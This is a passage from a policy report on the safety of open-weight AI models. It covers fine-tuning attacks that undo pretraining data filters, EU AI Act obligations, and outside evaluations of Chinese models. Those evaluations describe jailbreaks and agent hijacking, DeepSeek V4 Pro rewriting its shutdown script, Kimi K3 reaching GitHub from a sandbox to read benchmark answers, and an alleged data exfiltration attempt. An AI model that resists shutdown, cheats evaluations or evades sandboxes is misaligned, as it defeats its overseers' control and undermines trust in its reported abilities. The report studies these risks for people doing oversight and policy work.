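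The models trained on filtered data performed about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, but first had to fix it because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. (The 55% that Dombrowski and colleagues reported for the smallest Llama model may therefore reflect rather little knowledge.) O'Brien's team discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

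The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. They used up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any earlier study they compared. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training.

Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it rapidly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material. This matters for the many companies that adapt open models to their own work, because they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

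### A filtered model can still read

A model can use information it never learned if someone includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they received the relevant abstract with each question. An attacker can do much the same by connecting a model to a search engine or a collection of documents.

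Circuit breaking helped when the attacker gave the model documents, because it impaired the model's ability to use them. Circuit breaking and filtering together also resisted some attacks better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

How serious this is depends on what help the attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search tool could find and read the same documents without the model, so the model may add little. It may add more if the attacker needs help understanding or applying them. But a model ignorant of biology may search the field badly, just as human novices search a field less well than experts do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether this is true of large models. Such a test would be useful before relying on filtering, since developers increasingly give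 their models search tools.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. A detailed scientific fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost anywhere. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents full of false biology to try to mislead an attacker's model, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The details of the filter may also matter, since OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss appeared to give little protection.

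### The price of 10,000 steps

The attack that the filtered models resisted was very cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one full run took about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. They treat this as roughly the price of undoing the filter, while O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as an amount their models withstood. The difference matters little in practice, because an attacker who failed after spending $50 could easily spend more.

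O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training text. The WMDP questions and accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The real material might be harder to assemble, and few people have the expertise to judge it.

This is the best argument for filtering, but it no longer holds once one capable group publishes the data or a retrained model. It is also weaker where the data are already public, as Maiwald and colleagues found for protein sequences.

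### What the 2026 experiments add

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were less than a hundredth of the size of Muse Spark Open, so a developer would need to know whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Most researchers cannot afford to train large models many times, and small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so several teams have used medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects. They try to produce a model that is bad at medicine but still good at neighbouring subjects such as biology.

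Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A web page about farming that mentions a disease could stay in the data with only the medical words hidden. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering withheld more knowledge from larger models. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold reduction in compute.

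An attacker can avoid making up that 7,000-fold difference by training the model on medical text alone. When Rathi and Radford tested this, undoing their token filter took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a widely used unlearning method, while undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much. They also tested whether a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

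Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Developers of biological models such as Evo 2 and ESM3 already rely on filtering training data to limit what their open models know about viruses. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. The larger models lost more of their ability on viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the omitted sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, for less than $80 even at the largest size.

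Restoring the ability to model viral sequences cost at least thirty times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 150-million-parameter model, a twentyfold difference in size. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But by a rough extrapolation, if the cost kept rising about in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model a hundred times larger would cost around $8,000, while OpenAI assumed its attacker could spend millions of dollars.

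In their November 2026 paper *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL reported a way to strengthen filtering. They first removed the fifth of the training data with the most medical content. Then, during the original training, they made regular updates that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. This combines the two approaches by leaving material out and training the model against learning it.

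The table gives their results for a model with about one billion parameters. It shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
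| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little loss of general ability. But two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training text, and the attack eventually undid every defence in the table. Measured by performance on medical questions, suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack, when the two models did about equally badly. Glarou and Jaggi do not claim that the trend will continue in larger models or apply to truly hazardous subjects.

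The 2026 studies' results also differ on whether filtering is easier or harder to undo in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less medical text to recover, as a share of their original training data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the absolute amount needed to undo document filtering also fell slightly with size, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens. But Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more data. They trained every model on the same amount of data, while the other two teams gave larger models more, so the shares are not strictly comparable. Until researchers run such experiments on much larger language models, a developer cannot safely assume that size will make its filter more durable.

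### What a durability test should report

O'Brien and colleagues reported that filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of hostile training, while in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments it failed after 100,000 tokens. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a larger model could answer difficult questions about hazardous biology, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a small model predicted medical text. A model can learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer hard questions about it. A claim that a safeguard "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little without the model's size, the text used in the attack and the definition of success.

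Casper and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against the full range of known modifications, because a safeguard that survives one kind often fails against another. They say testers should also vary the settings and training data of each attack, since both strongly affect the outcome. Testers also need to settle how to measure an attacker's effort, which researchers variously count in steps, tokens, computing or labour. A defence that resists thousands of steps may still be weak if those steps take minutes and cost tens of dollars. As of March 2026, no testing framework covered the full range of modifications. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they expect.

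Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like those manufacturers make about safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open. A developer could similarly report that its safeguard withstood certain kinds of fine-tuning, on stated data and up to a stated cost, in all 20 runs with different seeds.

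Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute consider filtering and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models. The institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, and acknowledges that no current method offers a hard guarantee of safety.

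Filtering makes such an audit more important, because a filtered model may look harmless until someone trains it on the missing material. The developer is unusually well placed to test this because it has the documents it removed. Before release, it can train a copy of the model on them and measure the cost of training and the copy's capabilities. Maiwald and colleagues did this with their protein models, but OpenAI did not with gpt-oss. If the retrained copy is dangerous, the filter has only made a dangerous model more expensive to produce, and the developer has to decide whether the added expense is enough to justify publishing the weights.

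## The European Union's AI Act: legal duties for the most capable open models

The European Union's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the most capable models, including open ones, the Act does much of what SB 1047 would have done in California. Developers must assess these models for severe risks before release and keep assessing them afterwards.

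The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these rules and intends to enforce them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and supplies it in the EU under its own name, even if that company is based elsewhere or offers the model for free. When a developer uploads its weights to a site like Hugging Face, the developer is the provider, not the site.

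### What an open licence excuses

*Article 53* in the European Commission's text of the Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results, and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there.

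A model with published weights qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. The licence may include proportionate safety restrictions.

The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency that documentation is meant to provide. Weights reveal little about training data, so the copyright and data duties remain. The exemption does not cover what the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to a recital (an explanatory passage that precedes the Act's articles), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse such a model.

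The safety duties apply only to models in this class and have no open-source exemption. These rules do not require developers of models below this class, whether open or closed, to test for catastrophic misuse.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

A model belongs to the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text presumes this for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is well above the EU threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b may be below it. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would amount to 10^25 operations only if the chips sustained about two-thirds of their top speed, and training runs rarely do.

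The count includes computing used to generate private training data. When a new model learns from a larger one, a technique called distillation, the count leaves out the computing used to train the larger model. A developer can therefore use distillation to produce a fairly capable open model with a low official total.

The Commission can also add a model to the class even if it falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Recital 111 lists factors the Commission should consider, such as the training data, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools.

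A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the notice will often be due before training starts. The provider can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of this class. That is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

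### From legal duty to release decision

*Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires the provider to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the provider should evaluate the model particularly before it first goes on the market.

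The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into steps. The code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. Signatories first write a framework that sets measurable capability levels for each risk and explains how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

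Before release, the company works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, later improvements in capability, and people disabling the safeguards. The margin addresses the problem that a passed test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, but the company chooses how large the margin is.

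If the risks are too high, the company must reduce them and repeat the assessment. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, given how it distributes the model. No published safeguard withstands a well-funded attacker who has the weights, so a developer of open weights will mostly have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Samwald and colleagues also suggest staged release, in which the developer at first offers monitored access without releasing the weights.

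The company sends a full report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the company sends an interim report without delay. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model. This lack of prior approval matters more for an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have the weights before anyone at the Office has read the full report. A company can still restrict a hosted model if the Office finds a serious flaw in the report.

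### Testing without safeguards, and by whom

The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so testing only the shipped model, as Meta did with Llama 2, would not satisfy it. Testers should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that does not refuse requests. They must be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers in the company's own scenarios, and the Code lists fine-tuning among the methods. The company must also report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out.

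A company that followed these instructions would do something close to OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss. However, the Code sets no minimum budget. It mentions a helpful-only version with the words "if it exists", so a company could argue that it doesn't have to build one. That argument is weak for an open-weight model, because the company has a duty to match real attackers, and removing refusals is among the first things an attacker would do.

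Independent evaluators with no financial dependence on the company must also test the model before release. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. If a company searches early and finds no qualified evaluators, it can go ahead without them but must count their absence as extra uncertainty.

After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the gpt-oss review.

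### Models "similarly safe or safer"

A company doesn't have to use outside evaluators before or after release if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed the full assessment, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It also must not create a materially different route to harm or have known features that would make it more dangerous.

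This avoids repeating expensive tests on a slightly altered model, but small increases could add up. Suppose a reference model scores 50 on a biology test and each of five successors scores one point more than the last. Each increase might count as minor, and the Code does not stop a successor that has passed its own assessment from becoming the next reference. The fifth model would then score 55. The company would still have to judge each model's risk acceptable in absolute terms, but no outside evaluator would have tested that judgement since the original reference model.

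The exemption should rarely apply when the new model is open and the reference model is hosted. Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards as sources of risk, so publishing the weights is a relevant difference between the two models. Under the Code, OpenAI could hardly have skipped outside evaluation of gpt-oss just because it scored below o3.

Using a rival's open model as the reference is also difficult because the company needs the weights and all the other information required for a full assessment, which most developers do not publish.

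### When a company that fine-tunes becomes a provider

Companies often fine-tune somebody else's model and offer the result under their own name. The European Commission treats such a company as a new provider only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

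Suppose a company starts from a systemic-risk model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, such as Llama 3.1 405B. A third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $13 million at the 2024 price of $100 million per 10^26. The table compares this with other cases, assuming each company supplies its version in the EU.

| Original training | Modification | Line | Result for the modifier |
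|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^22 (about $50,000) | 1.27 × 10^25 | No provider duties |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 (about $5 million) | 1.27 × 10^25 | No provider duties |
| Unknown, but in the systemic-risk class | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| 6 × 10^24, below the class | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Provider; the total of 1.1 × 10^25 brings the model into the class |

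The same $5 million modification has different legal consequences depending on whether the modifier knows how much computing went into training the original model. A developer that publishes that figure therefore spares some modifiers the safety duties. In the last case, neither company used 10^25 operations, but the Commission counts the computing used to produce existing weights, so the combined model crosses the threshold.

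A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. Anyone who modifies an ordinary model only has to document their own changes.

This rule is weak because the amount of computing used in a modification is a poor measure of how much the modification changes the risk. The $50,000 modification is about 0.13% of the original training, far below the numerical threshold, but it could remove all the model's refusals. That would arguably change the systemic risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying test. The Commission calls the threshold indicative, so it could decide differently in a particular case, but it expects few current modifications to make anyone a provider.

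The guidelines do not state who is responsible for the risk from smaller modifications. But they justify the line on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should cover them in its own assessment. SB 1047 would have assigned responsibility in much the same way, though its drafters tried to write this into the law.

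### Monitoring copies the developer cannot see

The duty to assess and reduce risk lasts throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues list ways to monitor a released model, including user reports, rewards for finding flaws, and watching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Some of these work for open weights. A developer can count the modified copies on Hugging Face and test the popular ones, but it cannot see how people use copies on their own computers.

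Incident reporting has a similar gap. The Code gives a company two days to report its model's role in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that hosts a closed model may find evidence of this in its own records, but an open-weight developer will usually have to learn of it from the police, journalists or other companies.

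*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that the Code recognises this difficulty and encourages open developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to users. That is probably how it will work in practice, but the Code's monitoring measure has no exception for open models and requires "appropriate" monitoring from everyone.

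A company must also update its report if new evidence seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. An open-weight developer cannot apply what it learns to copies people have already downloaded, so an update is mainly useful for deciding whether to publish the next model.

The Code requires the company to state at the outset which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. This requirement is especially useful for open-weight models because some of those conditions, such as cheaper computing and better fine-tuning methods, are almost certain to arise. If the company's case for release depends on attacks staying expensive, that weakness should be visible in the report.

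The exception to this continuing responsibility is the duty to protect the weights from theft, which ends once the company publishes them, because anyone can then download them.

### Who signed, and what changed in August 2026

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and PPC Land reported its refusal when the Commission released the guidelines. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are not on it either. OpenAI and Mistral have published open weights, but many of the most important open-weight developers have not signed.

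A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Act applies to Chinese and American developers that supply models in the EU, but a developer can avoid it by clearly excluding distribution and use there. If a company then builds the excluded model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider.

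The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine can change what a company does before release, but recalling an open-weight model would not remove copies already downloaded.

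Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so it does not get the extra time.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act just before the enforcement powers began. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed key obligations, including those for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The amended text keeps both the 10^25 threshold and the limit on the open-source exemption.

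### The case for releasing models in tiers

The Act's exemption for open models rests partly on their benefits for research and innovation. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel acknowledge that these models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers test AI directly. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing. That is a good reason to give researchers access to the weights, but it does not justify publishing them before testing for severe risks.

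Other objections concern who bears the duties. Kapoor and colleagues thought open developers might be unable to meet downstream obligations, and the Act's monitoring duty is a clear example of one. The duty to test before release is easier to defend because the developer can carry it out.

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with tiers, in which a model becomes more widely available as the evidence for its safety improves. Most current models could probably remain open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only verified researchers download it, as some medical databases do with their data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. AI safety institutes would help set common thresholds.

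Common thresholds would fill a gap. The AI Act divides models into classes, but under the Code each company decides which risks are acceptable. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can therefore freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The verified-download tier is harder to defend because one dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA showed. A sandbox avoids this by keeping the weights with the host, though researchers may be unable to run every experiment they want. The Centre for Future Generations also places some hope in tamper-resistant safeguards such as TAR, which Qi and colleagues had already found easy to defeat.

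Open-source advocates have reason to worry about who would control access. The Centre accepts that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. It thinks withholding them may be the safest course if governments, safety institutions and technical experts broadly agree. But Zuckerberg thinks that concentrating advanced AI in a few institutions is a danger in itself.

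## Chinese open-weight models: what outside testers found after release

The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM) released many of the strongest open-weight models of 2025 and 2026. Much of the public evidence about these models' safety comes from outsiders, including government institutes, security companies and nonprofits. Most of these testers began work after the weights were public, so they could warn people about a model but could not influence the developer's decision to release it.

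### What the developers had published

The developers had published some safety results of their own. DeepSeek's appeared in a September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, eight months after the company released the weights. DeepSeek rated the model moderately safe on its own and safer with the company's filters. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes red-teaming with several kinds of jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Both companies tested models with their refusals in place. Casper and colleagues found no published tests by Moonshot or Alibaba of tampered copies of their models.

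Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and reported strong coding scores, but nothing on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the agency's results with Z.ai's. Z.ai also co-wrote a guide to managing open-weight risks with Concordia AI (Tse et al., 2026).

Z.ai may well have run such tests and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid showing attackers what the model could do for them, but outsiders cannot check or learn from private tests. American developers have a similar problem. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduces Concordia AI's tracking of 15 developers worldwide, says that companies' self-assessments lack common standards and independent verification.

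### American tests of DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

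A determined attacker can download R1-0528 and train the refusals away, so the jailbreak result adds little to what is known about the risk from such attackers. The hijacking result matters more for a company that runs the model unmodified, because the company is the victim of a hijacking.

CAISI's summary of the evaluation has an obvious national slant. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the evaluation one of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but listed no equivalent measure for American government narratives. It also reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That was fair for those models, but by the following summer British testers had found newer Chinese models much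 cheaper than comparable American ones.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published in July 2026, is more measured. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on ten tasks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

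CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their service-side filters on, and the Chinese models without any added filters. This reflects how people use them, and CAISI discloses it. But part of the gap in results comes from comparing hosted models with downloaded ones, and would appear even if all the models were American. CAISI did not test copies with the refusals removed, and it presents its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse a model.

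### Jailbreaks over a whole conversation

Cisco, the American networking company, compared eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025). Three were Chinese: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.5-Air. Its software attacked each model with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, two to ten times as often as single prompts.

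A model can therefore do well on one-off harmful requests and still comply when a user persists. The longer attacks succeeded least often against Google's Gemma 3 and most often against Mistral's Large 2, so Cisco's results don't divide neatly into safe Western models and unsafe Chinese ones. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems and had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

FAR.AI tested V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. Pelrine's *Security Stress Test* reports that low-skill attackers got past the model's refusals 98–100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on V4 Pro unchanged. DeepSeek could have learned of this weakness from public sources and trained against it before publishing the new weights.

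### DeepSeek's shutdown test

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro on 13 August 2026 and later paid Beijing-based Concordia AI to assess it. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026), the two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

The result that drew the most attention came from tests of loss of control. Concordia gave V4 Pro a task in a work environment containing a script that would switch the model off when the task was done. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that the model disabled the script in 40% of relevant runs without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

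The 40% figure is the better guide for a downloaded copy, because the user can run the model without guardrails. But it is a share of scripted test cases, so it does not predict how often the model would resist in everyday use. The public summary omits the number of cases. If Concordia had run 50 of each kind, the 28-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

Faisal also reports signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 80% of the runs without guardrails. If the 40% and the 80% describe the same runs, at least half of the runs in which the model disabled the script also showed these signs. The model may have treated the script as part of a puzzle, in which case the result exaggerates the danger. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Concordia concludes that the scores are an early warning, not a direct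 guide to real-world behaviour, and cautions against reading intent into them.

A month earlier, a second Chinese safety group, Fangcun AI, had similarly reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Concordia's wider assessment rated the model's dangerous abilities below those of the most advanced systems in all five areas it covered: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Stan (2026), citing the South China Morning Post in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that the August version was much safer than April's. But when Concordia used attacks that adapted to the model's refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points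 out of 100. The guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points.

Concordia tested the model only through an interface, as a customer would use it. It did not fine-tune a copy, so the assessment does not show what an attacker could do with the weights, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. Concordia, a Beijing firm, also had interests of its own, since it was paid by DeepSeek and had co-written the risk guide with Z.ai. Still, it reached much the same conclusion about DeepSeek's safeguards as CAISI and FAR.AI had about earlier versions. Concordia and CAISI, an American agency told to assess "adversary" AI, have little reason to share a bias, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

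### Kimi K3: an assessment before the weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed.

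Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. It did much worse on 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of a target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the tasks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or the Chrome tasks.

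Moonshot then published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 was well short of the closed models at hacking, but better than any open-weight model available until then. The marginal risk from K3 depends on whether an attacker would otherwise have used GLM-5.2 or found a way around a closed model's safeguards.

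### The reported escape of Kimi K3

In August several news outlets reported that K3 had broken out of a test environment. The story came from Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity start-up that had been testing the model on defensive tasks. Frontier had built the environment with Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI.

*A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Frontier's own report at length. The sandbox blocked most of the web but left a few sites open so that software could install updates, and one of them was GitHub, which hosted the benchmark. K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the benchmark and read the answer from the files. "Escape" overstates what happened, because K3 used a connection that the testers had left open, exploited no flaw in the sandbox and attacked nobody.

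Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed both the leak and the model. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that K3 lacked guardrails, which made it "a very good hacking model". UK AISI replied that Inspect had no inherent vulnerability and that Frontier's configuration caused the problem. Ticong notes in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) that Frontier had not meant to allow internet access.

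On the published evidence, UK AISI is right about the sandbox. Singer's conclusion about hacking goes further than the incident supports, because reading an answer file takes little hacking skill. The behaviour wasn't limited to Chinese or open models. UK AISI had said in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) points out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently left their test environments and hacked real companies. Those models were unreleased, or testers had deliberately lowered their safeguards, whereas anyone could download K3.

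The incident also shows that a test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model solved the tasks itself. A model that finds the answer key gets a higher score than its ability justifies, and a developer could withhold a harmless model as a result. Frontier recommends blocking network access by default and checking the record of what the model did as well as its final answer.

In October 2026 Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). That would be serious for a company running the model on confidential data. But one competitor's test is weak evidence, and the Kimi episode shows how much such results depend on the test set-up. If Alibaba has published the weights, other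 testers can try to reproduce the result.

### How far open models trail closed ones

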